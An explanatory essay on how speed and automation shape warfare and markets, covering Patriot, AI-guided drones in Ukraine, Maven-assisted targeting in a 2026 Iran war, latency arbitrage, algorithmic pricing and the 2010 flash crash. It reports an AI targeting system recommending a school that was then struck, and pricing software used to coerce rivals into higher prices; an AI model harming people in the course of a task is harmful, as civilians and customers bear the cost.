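As engineers automated more of Patriot over 25 years, the crew's job gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, but nobody redesigned the job or the training to match. The operators were left with whatever the machine couldn't do, including noticing its mistakes, which they had hardly ever practised. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that recommended running the system manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and training that included confusing situations and surprises. The training seems at least as important, because a crew that has learned to trust the icon will approve the shot even when it has more control.

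### Drones that lose their pilots

Most strike drones in Ukraine are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, which both armies jam. The Christian Science Monitor reported in November 2024 that, according to a Ukrainian official, hit rates had fallen to between 30% and 50% for most units, and to as little as 10% for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted hit rates of about 80% with AI.

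The AI in these drones usually does one fairly narrow job. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and locks on to it. Software then tracks the target and steers the last stretch, even if the signal fails. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes a module that takes over for the final 400 to 500 metres. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls the use of AI partial, because it improves certain functions without making the whole drone autonomous.

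AI appears to make drones much more likely to hit their targets, though the figures are uncertain. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a think tank's finding that AI raised the odds of a hit three- or four-fold. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of *Forbes* (2025), developers claimed a hit rate of 80%, while front-line commanders reported mixed results. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters in November 2025 that his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance. None of these reports is a controlled comparison, and units may well save their better drones for particular targets or pilots.

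Even a three-fold gain in the hit rate could make each hit much cheaper. If a $500 drone hits one time in five, each hit costs $2,500. A $100 module that raises the hit rate to three in five would cut that to $1,000.

Terminal-guidance software helps mainly by letting an attack continue after the drone loses its radio link. Its faster reactions probably matter little. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 16 seconds to cover the last 450 metres, which is plenty of time for a person to steer. The Forbes report also found that human pilots were still superior, which suggests that the software's advantage isn't its reflexes. Both armies also get around jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which keep a human pilot throughout and need no terminal guidance.

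Ukraine's long-range drones compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images because jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Russia has copied the self-guidance used in Ukraine's short-range drones, or developed it independently. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers announced serial production of a self-guiding attack drone in May 2025, so any Ukrainian lead may be temporary.

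### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could use it with Anthropic's language model Claude to list targets, rank them by importance and revise the list after each attack.

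American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These official counts of targets struck don't measure how many strikes achieved their purpose.

Software's contribution to this pace is harder to determine. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the one that opened the Iraq war in 2003. The two comparisons may measure different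 things, but neither separates the effect of the software from that of the number of aircraft and missiles available.

Other claims are more precise but no more reliable. Akita (2026), in *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran*, repeats a think tank's statement that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from finding the target to completing the strike. The think tank also said the preparatory analysis took 90 minutes, compared with 100 days for 328 human analysts. Akita gives no method for either figure.

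There is better evidence that Maven speeds up gathering data, spotting possible targets and matching them with weapons. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000.

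In Cukor's proportions, a target that used to take 100 minutes of work needed 97 minutes of gathering and three of thinking. If software now does all the gathering, an analyst who still thinks about each target for three minutes can handle 33 times as many. But those three minutes no longer follow an hour and a half of collecting records on a building, which gave the analyst many chances to notice that the records disagreed.

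People remained in the loop, at least formally. Analysts validated the computer's labels, and officers were supposed to review every target before a strike. If a single team had reviewed the first day's thousand targets one after another over 24 hours, it would have had 86 seconds for each, while ten teams dividing the work would have had about 14 minutes. But planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the time pressure must have varied a lot.

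### The school at Minab

On the first morning, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its own findings.

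The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) found that by 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and that satellite images showed public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled it a military target. An analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody acted on the note because the systems holding the information weren't connected.

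Bloomberg, citing people involved in the unpublished inquiry, reported that Maven played a part in the strike. According to EconoTimes' summary, the system recommended the site as a target, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays further details from Bloomberg. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, which it didn't do. The command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

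Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a different explanation. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets the United States had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They said AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets.

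The two accounts are compatible on the main point. The error was in the records long before Maven recommended the site, and years of slower work had failed to correct it. A slower campaign might therefore have hit the school too, but it would have given people more time to look at a recent satellite image, and a larger civilian-harm team would have been more likely to do so. The military had a reason to strike many places on the first day, before people and equipment could move, but the building itself could not move.

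As with Patriot, people relied on a fast system to catch an error that it wasn't designed to catch. Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian harm who had briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot two decades earlier, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Machines can also help with checking. After Minab, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and the American command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Neither has published results.

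### After the target list ran short

By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to a report that O'Connor cites. Iran had not given in. Khamenei had died on the first day of the war, but his son succeeded him. In late August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described an unresolved nuclear programme, disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and an American shift from military to economic pressure. The war was also running down American military stocks, which faster targeting does not replenish.

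Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Events so far fit his criticism. The strikes badly damaged Iran's armed forces, and their early pace may have prevented some Iranian attacks. But Iran could still pressure the United States by threatening tankers, and a mine already in the water doesn't depend on a headquarters that a missile can hit. In Boyd's terms, the Americans had a much faster tempo, but their opponent could absorb the strikes and respond elsewhere.

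A slower campaign might have done no better, and the choice of war aims probably mattered more than any software. On December 3, CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that Iran was still claiming that ships were hitting mines. By then, President Trump was praising a naval blockade, which works over months and had turned back 163 vessels.

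## What do traders gain from being faster, and who pays for it?

Researchers can measure how much money traders gain by being first. In a typical latency-arbitrage race, a market maker in London is offering to sell 200 shares of a company at £10.01 when index futures jump in Chicago, making each share worth £10.02. The computers of the market maker and three rival firms receive the new futures price at almost the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and each rival sends an order to buy at £10.01 that will expire if it can't trade immediately.

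One rival's order reaches the exchange first, and another's arrives seven microseconds (millionths of a second) later. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, so the first rival buys all 200 shares and makes £2. The second rival's order expires, and the market maker's attempt to cancel comes too late.

Traders call this sniping. The market maker had the same information as its rivals, and its computer may have been just as fast. But it sent one message to cancel its offer while they sent three to trade on it, so at equal speeds it would get there first only about one time in four. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market, because somebody profits from public news even if everyone sees it at the same instant.

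Market makers pass this cost on to ordinary investors. If a market maker loses £2 to snipers ten times a day and makes 100 trades a day with ordinary investors, it needs an extra 20p from each of those trades to cover the loss. It gets the money by charging investors slightly more when it sells and paying them slightly less when it buys.

### How to count races

The public record of this race would show only an ordinary purchase of 200 shares at £10.01. To find races, Aquilina and colleagues needed the failed messages in the London records, which Britain's financial regulator had used its legal powers to obtain. They analysed roughly 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest companies, sent over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. Equipment at the outer edge of the exchange's network had timestamped each message on arrival.

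The researchers counted an event as a race if at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one participant had to be trying to trade, since two market makers cancelling their offers aren't competing. At least one of the messages sent to the exchange had to succeed and at least one had to fail. Finally, the messages had to arrive at the same time, which is hard to define because a precise enough clock would show a gap between any two messages.

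They solved this by asking whether the second participant could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more microseconds to respond. If a second message arrived 100 microseconds after the first, its sender couldn't yet have known about the first, so both senders were probably reacting to the same earlier event. The window for treating messages this way varied with how busy the exchange was, up to 500 microseconds.

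By this definition, the average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Fewer than four a day would have occurred by chance if messages had arrived at random. The races in a typical share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for about 22% of the day's trading by value. Shares in the next 250 companies had about 70 races a day each.

The average race had about three participants, and somebody trying to trade beat the market maker about 90% of the time. The market maker often didn't try to cancel. The six firms that won the most races tried to cancel in about 35% of the races for their own offers, compared with about 8% for everyone else. The researchers' best guess is that a slower firm usually learns its offer is stale only when it hears that somebody has taken it.

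### Six firms and everyone else

The top three firms won about 55% of the races in London, and the top six won 82%. The same six also made most of the losing attempts, because they entered so many races. But they took most of their profits from other participants. The six did about 80% of the sniping and had made only 42% of the offers that snipers took. Two of them also did a good deal of market making. The other four took about five times as much liquidity in races as they provided.

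Being fast gave market makers only limited protection. Within ten seconds of a race, the top six firms had lost an average of 1.7 basis points on the offers that snipers took, and everyone else had lost 1.9. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, or £1 on £10,000.) Both groups could afford to keep making standing offers because they earned a small profit on them outside races.

Some investors lose to snipers directly. In about 12% of races, the share's best price had changed just beforehand in a way that suggests fast firms were competing to accept an unusually generous offer, posted by the trading program of an investment fund that wanted to trade soon. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko studied who lost money to high-frequency firms in American index futures, using data that included August 2010. The firms made most of their profits from other short-term traders, but they also profited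 from institutions, small private investors and slower market makers.

### Half a basis point

Aquilina and colleagues divided the total profits from all the London races by the value of all trading and got 0.42 basis points. The figure rises to 0.53 if only the trades outside races bear the cost, as the theory implies. At that rate, somebody who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 53p because of the races, and a pension fund that trades £1 billion pays about £53,000.

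Investors in the sample paid an average of about 3.2 basis points above the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask when they bought, or received that much below it when they sold. Dividing 0.53 by 3.2 gives the researchers' estimate that trading would be about 17% cheaper without latency arbitrage. This assumes that competition would force market makers to pass on the whole saving. The estimate also depends on the time window used to define a race. It falls to 7% with a window of 50 microseconds and rises to 42% with a window of three milliseconds, because the longer window includes slower firms that were also racing.

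The same method puts profits in British shares at about £60 million a year. For stock markets worldwide, the researchers estimated about $5 billion a year, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Their estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually busy, is about $7 billion. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the British one because it applies a rate from one exchange in 2015 to countries with quite different markets. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where closely linked prices create many opportunities for sniping.

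Latency arbitrage accounts for more than a fifth of trading volume in London, so a lobbyist for high-frequency firms was wrong, at least there, to call widespread latency arbitrage a myth. The loss is 53p on £10,000, which is smaller than Michael Lewis's word "rigged" suggests in his book *Flash Boys*, though a fund manager whose offers keep losing races might understandably use the same word.

### A prize that doesn't shrink

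Competition normally reduces these profits. If one trader buys something in Chicago and sells it for slightly more in New York, others do the same until the price gap is barely worth trading on. But the gaps that Budish and colleagues measured between linked American securities stayed just as profitable even as they closed much sooner. According to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, the researchers concluded that the arms race doesn't affect the size of the opportunity.

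The profit available depends on how far the price jumps and how many shares are on offer at the old price. A faster computer only changes which trader reaches those shares first.

Two firms competing for such a prize face a dilemma. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and each firm can spend 3 on faster equipment. If neither spends, each wins half the time and gets 5 on average. If only one spends, it wins every race and nets 7, while the other gets nothing. If both spend, each again wins half the time but nets only 2 on average.

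| | Firm B doesn't invest | Firm B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A doesn't invest** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| **Firm A invests** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Firm A is better off investing whatever firm B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B doesn't invest, and 2 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both invest and end up with 2 each instead of 5, even if they foresee this outcome. This holds for any equipment that costs less than 5, which is half the prize. When faster equipment appears, the firms have to decide again.

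If the two firms agreed not to invest, each would be 3 better off. Investors would be no better off, because market makers would still lose the prize of 10 to the two slow firms and recover it from investors. To help investors, an exchange would have to remove the prize itself, for example by collecting orders for a moment and then matching them all at once.

The example can also explain why so few firms compete. If three firms invest, they spend 9 in total and split a prize of 10, so each keeps 0.33 after costs. A fourth firm would stay out, because its entry would reduce each firm's share to 2.5, which is less than the equipment costs.

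### What the fastest firm earns

Real trading firms do better than this, partly because they aren't equally fast. Baron and colleagues estimated that a firm outside the five fastest earned about 11,000 kronor a day ($1,400 at the time) from trading 25 Swedish shares. The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much, about $6,500. It corresponds to the firm in the two-firm example that invests while its rival holds back.

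Firms had to keep getting faster to stay first. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The rest of the top five started far behind but had nearly caught up by then. Firms outside the top five hardly got faster, and their typical best times remained in the thousandths of a second. Many of them probably weren't trying to win these races. Only about half of the firms that could have bought the exchange's 2012 upgrade did so immediately, and firms can use fast computers to make money in other ways, such as analysing news better.

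The exchange's upgrades provide evidence that a better rank raises earnings, but from only seven cases, three in which a firm moved up the ranking and four in which a firm moved down. That is too few to rule out that the firms that moved up were also improving in other ways.

When index futures moved, the fastest firms were more likely than others to trade shares in the same direction within a second. They were also less likely to be on the wrong side of such trades, because they had already withdrawn their own offers. The same firm may therefore use the same computers for both market making and sniping.

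Because the fastest firms make so many trades, a small advantage on each can produce a very reliable income. Virtu, one of the largest high-frequency firms, reported a single losing day in 1,238 days of trading, even though its chief executive has said that only 51% or 52% of its trades make money. If a firm made 10,000 independent trades a day, each with a 51.5% chance of winning and the same amount at stake, it would lose money on only about one day in 740.

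It is harder to say how much of the income firms spend on the race. Published accounts of five high-frequency firms show profit margins of 27% to 65% of trading revenue. In 2014, fixed costs, including technology and communications, were 18% to 27% of revenue at the three firms for which Baron and colleagues give figures. Equipment takes 60% in the two-firm example, so successful firms seem to keep much more of the income than the example suggests. But these accounts leave out firms that spent heavily and then gave up, whose spending was also part of the cost of the race.

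### Cheaper trading

Investors would not necessarily be better off with the old trading floors. The best-known evidence for automation comes from the New York Stock Exchange, where clerks used to update the best bid and ask by hand. In 2003 the exchange began to publish them automatically, starting with a few shares and adding the rest over several months. Trading algorithms rely on up-to-date prices, so they became more active in each share once its quotes were automated. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this staggered start in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) to separate the effect of algorithms from other changes in the market.

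One study found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between bid and ask prices for large companies' shares. It also made quoted prices more informative, because algorithms could update them when news arrived instead of waiting for a trade. The estimates for smaller companies' shares were too uncertain to show much.

A market maker with a slow clerk has to leave a wide margin between its buying and selling prices, to protect itself against news that might arrive before the clerk can change them. With a computer that can change prices at once, it needs a smaller margin. The computer also costs less than a clerk and can track hundreds of related prices.

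Automation also seems to have improved price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what people know. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan studied American shares traded on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. When high-frequency firms accepted other people's offers, they tended to push the price towards its new lasting level and away from temporary errors. They did so on the most volatile days as well as ordinary ones.

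The benefit is real, but the information was only a few seconds ahead of the market. A company deciding whether to build a factory gains nothing from knowing its share price three seconds sooner. Fast trading may even discourage slower research. Brian Weller, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), found that where algorithms were more active, share prices reflected less of the earnings news before companies announced it. Analysts have less reason to spend weeks studying a company if algorithms detect their buying and drive up the price before they finish buying.

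Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were renting faster cables and microwave links to save a few milliseconds. The savings from replacing people with computers are therefore a poor guide to the value of replacing a fast computer with a slightly faster one.

Two natural experiments address this question, and at first they seem to disagree. Brogaard, Björn Hagströmer and two colleagues studied a speed upgrade that the Stockholm exchange sold to traders in 2012. They found that liquidity improved for the whole market, including participants who hadn't bought the upgrade. The buyers were mostly market makers, who used the extra speed to avoid leaving stale offers in the market and so could make better ones.

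Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov studied what happened when heavy rain interrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New York. The fastest firms lost their advantage and had to use the same cables as everybody else. Trading became cheaper during these interruptions because market makers faced less risk that somebody with earlier news from Chicago would take their offers. Extra speed therefore does not always help the market.

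The effect of speed on trading costs probably depends on who gets faster. Speed lowers costs when it helps market makers withdraw stale offers, and raises them when it helps snipers take those offers first. An exchange that sells a faster connection to anyone can't predict which will happen. In London in 2015, snipers won nine races in ten, so the last few microseconds of speed seem to have cost investors money.

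### Shops that change their prices at different speeds

Retailers also compete on speed, but being slower doesn't necessarily hurt them. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the websites of Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens over about 18 months. Two retailers changed prices at any hour of the week, a third changed them once a day in the early morning, and the other two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

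The two fastest retailers appeared to be watching the others. When a weekly retailer changed a product's price, both became more likely to change their own price for it over the next three days. They also charged less. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones about 30% more. In a WOUB radio interview, MacKay gave the example of 15 Allegra tablets, which cost $12.99 at Amazon, $15.69 at Target and $17.99 at Walgreens.

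Brown and MacKay argue that even customers of the fastest retailer pay more than they would if all the retailers set their prices at the same time.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two shops sell similar tablets that cost them nothing. Each sells 100 packs a day, minus 20 for every pound of its own price, plus 10 for every pound of its rival's. If they set prices simultaneously, each charges £3.33 and makes about £222 a day.

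Now one shop gets software that reacts to the other's price. Its most profitable response is to add a penny for every four pence that the slow shop adds. The slow shop can work out that its rival's price will now rise with its own, so raising its price will lose it fewer customers than before. It raises its price to £3.57 and the fast shop charges £3.39, both higher than before. The slow shop now makes £223 a day and the fast one £230.

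In this example, the slow shop has no reason to catch up. If it bought the same software and both shops went back to setting prices simultaneously, it would lose about a pound a day. It can keep changing its prices on Sundays, and its customers pay more as a result. A slow trading firm in the race for stale offers, by contrast, gets nothing, so it has to speed up or leave.

The observed price gaps could have causes other than speed. A pharmacy chain, for example, may charge more because its customers are loyal or want to collect their tablets the same day. To estimate the effect of speed, Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the retailers' prices and market shares, then calculated what would happen if all five set prices simultaneously. The model implies that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by about 5% and profits by about 10%, and reduced customers' overall benefit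 from buying the medicines by about 4%. These estimates depend on the model's accuracy, but they don't require collusion between retailers.

In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) describe a more aggressive use of speed. The fast shop sets a high price and commits its software to undercutting the slow shop if the slow shop charges less than a certain amount. The threat works only if the software can carry it out quickly enough. Say a price cut would bring the slow shop an extra £40 a day until its rival reacts, then cost it £20 a day for the rest of the week. If the rival takes three days to react, the slow shop gains £120 and loses £80, so the cut is worthwhile. If the rival reacts within an hour, the slow shop gains less than £2 and loses about £139. It therefore keeps its price high, even if it cares only about this week's profits and has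 made no agreement with its rival.

In the model, the fast firm can earn more than its share of what a cartel would make, and customers can end up worse off than under a cartel. This requires a credible threat of a price war, which the software helps provide. A human manager might be tempted to call off an unprofitable price war, but firms tend to change their pricing rules much less often than the software changes prices. Vendors advertise speed to retailers. One sells a basic version that updates prices hourly and a premium version that responds to competitors within 90 seconds.

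No one has yet shown that coercion of this kind is common, but evidence from petrol stations suggests that faster pricing can raise prices. Brown and MacKay cite a study of German stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms led to more frequent price changes and higher prices. Where two stations competed, prices rose only if both had adopted the software. Brown and MacKay also cite a 2025 study by David Byrne and colleagues of a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer follow rivals' prices quickly. The study found that petrol cost more because firms differed in how often they could change their prices.

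The German result suggests that prices may not fall once everyone has the same technology. In Brown and MacKay's earlier model, too, prices can stay high when every retailer uses fast software that responds to its rivals. Each retailer knows that the others will match a price cut almost immediately, so a cut would win few customers and leave every retailer charging less.

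## How do fast markets crash?

On an ordinary day, the speed of trading makes little financial difference to most investors. Occasionally, prices fall very far and fast, then largely recover soon after. Traders call this a flash crash. The best-documented one hit American markets on May 6, 2010. It began in Chicago with the E-mini, the most heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, and spread to individual shares.

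Most accounts of that afternoon rely on a September 2010 report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Traders were already nervous, mainly about Greek government debt, and buyers had been withdrawing since the morning. Total bids in the E-mini order book fell from about 100,000 contracts early in the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser about how the staff did their analysis. But the bids nearest the current price hadn't thinned out, so a trader who looked only at those would have noticed nothing wrong.

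At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

A program following this rule can overwhelm a market even though it makes only 9% of the trades, because volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders buy those contracts and resell them to one another until the volume doubles, the program then sells 3,600, although no new buyers have arrived who want to keep them.

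High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts, but such firms rarely hold anything for long. From 2:41 to 2:44, they sold about 2,000 contracts to get rid of what they had accumulated, and the price fell by about 3%. Meanwhile, bids for only 15,000 contracts remained at 2:40, and for only about 1,000 some five minutes later.

In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The official report compared this trading to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds.

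At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but the exchange didn't match any. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price started to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

The program kept selling throughout. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price rose. The size of the sale therefore can't fully explain the crash, because the market could absorb faster selling when enough people were willing to buy.

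Speed still mattered because it determined how long those people had to respond. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts with a mix of manual and automated trading, but on May 6 it took about 19 minutes. A pension fund manager who might have bought at a 5% discount needed time to notice it, find out whether there was bad news, and get permission.

### Shares for a cent

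Many individual shares were still falling after the futures had started to recover. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, and the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to times published by CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed its own trading in these shares, but orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers.

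Accenture's shares sold for a cent because of placeholder bids, which didn't reflect anyone's view of what the company was worth. Market makers who had to quote prices at all times often did so with bids, such as one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. Once the real bids had gone, the exchanges' computers matched sellers with these placeholders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

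SEC staff spent the summer asking firms why they had stopped bidding. The firms said that rapid price moves had pushed them to their own limits on losses and positions, and that they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade safely on wrong data, and they didn't necessarily want to trade even if the data were right. Berman had expected to hear about technical trouble between exchanges.

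Each of these pauses made sense for the firm that made it, but together they removed the buyers. Berman calculated that nobody in the market put up $25 million to buy Procter & Gamble at a 23% discount, and the share price fell another 13 percentage points before it recovered.

Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from their pre-crash level. One investor had a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when the price falls to a set level, and it sold 100 Procter & Gamble shares at the bottom. That price was only 36% down, so the trade stood, and the investor lost about $2,200 on shares that recovered most of their value within minutes.

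### The argument over causes

Many people blamed high-frequency firms for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this in *The Flash Crash*, using records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before it, including which account was on each side. They classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders because these traded most often and kept their holdings small.

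The 16 accounts traded in much the same way during the fall as they had on the previous days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. As a group, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Traders who could hold larger positions bought most of this excess, and many of them were probably selling the equivalent shares at the same time, which spread the fall from Chicago to New York.

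The firms could do harm even while behaving normally. On ordinary days, they tend to take the last contracts on offer at a price just before it moves, which is the sniping that costs market makers money in London. On May 6 they kept doing this when there were hardly any buyers left, which presumably used up the remaining bids sooner. Berman similarly concluded that high-frequency firms did not start the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down".

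Kirilenko and colleagues broadly support the official report, but their findings aren't independent of it. Several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC, and the report's account of the futures market drew on an early version of their paper.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, looked for a cause in the hours before the sale. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed people, and the researchers call order flow "toxic" when this risk is high. To calculate their measure of toxicity, VPIN, they divide trading into batches of equal volume and average the imbalance between buying and selling over recent batches. If buyers and sellers each initiate 500 trades in a batch of 1,000 contracts, the imbalance is zero. If sellers initiate 900 and buyers 100, it is 80%. The researchers found that VPIN rose in the hours and days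 before the crash, which could explain why market makers were ready to leave.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) objected in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that the measure reached its record high after the crash and was generally a poor predictor of short-run volatility. Easley and colleagues (2014) replied that the tests used a method they didn't advocate. VPIN could have risen before the crash and still peaked afterwards, so the timing of the peak doesn't refute the explanation. But it does make VPIN much less useful as an alarm, which has to stand out before the event and not on too many other days.

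Five years after the crash, American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it. He had used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders a little above the market price and kept moving them so that nobody could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, is meant to make other traders expect heavy selling. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders on May 6 were worth $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell. He admitted to contributing to the imbalance in the order book.

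The claim that he caused the crash is harder to believe. He cancelled the orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and the CFTC found that he had manipulated the market on at least 11 other days. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the full order book at millisecond intervals and found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as his and later price changes. They considered the official explanation sufficient, though they acknowledged that some algorithm might have been monitoring those distant orders.

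Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that the public feed's delay in reporting trades in a large S&P 500 fund began to grow at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began labelling the trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Firms may have withdrawn because of the outdated prices, or the rush of trading may have delayed the reports. Berman's interviews point towards the second explanation, because most liquidity suppliers had direct feeds from the exchanges.

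Trading on different exchanges may also have become disconnected. The same shares trade on many exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally keep prices aligned by buying where a share is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, found signs that this arbitrage broke down, which would leave a large seller with only the buyers on one exchange. In their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, they report that prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares in which this happened first were also the first to crash.

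The official account still seems the best one. A very large automatic sale hit a market that had already lost half its buyers, and fast traders passed the contracts around but could not keep them. Fragmentation helps explain why the shares fell so sharply. It is still unclear why the last buyers left in those particular minutes, and the answer may lie in the settings of programs that researchers have never seen.

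### One firm's mistake

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, ruined itself in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The New York Stock Exchange was launching a new service for small investors that morning, and Knight had updated the program that sent its orders. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and orders for the new service switched it on.

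The program, among other things, sent small orders to the market until a customer's order was complete. The old function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. By the time it stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion, according to the SEC. It lost more than $460 million.

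Compliance Week reports that an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails identifying a related error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them straight away. The emails weren't designed as alarms. Once trading started, Knight's engineers guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. The new orders then triggered the old function on those servers too.

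A person who made the same mistake by telephone might have bought too many shares in one company before somebody questioned it. The missed server led to a disaster because the program was fast enough to make a huge number of trades before anyone could diagnose the fault.

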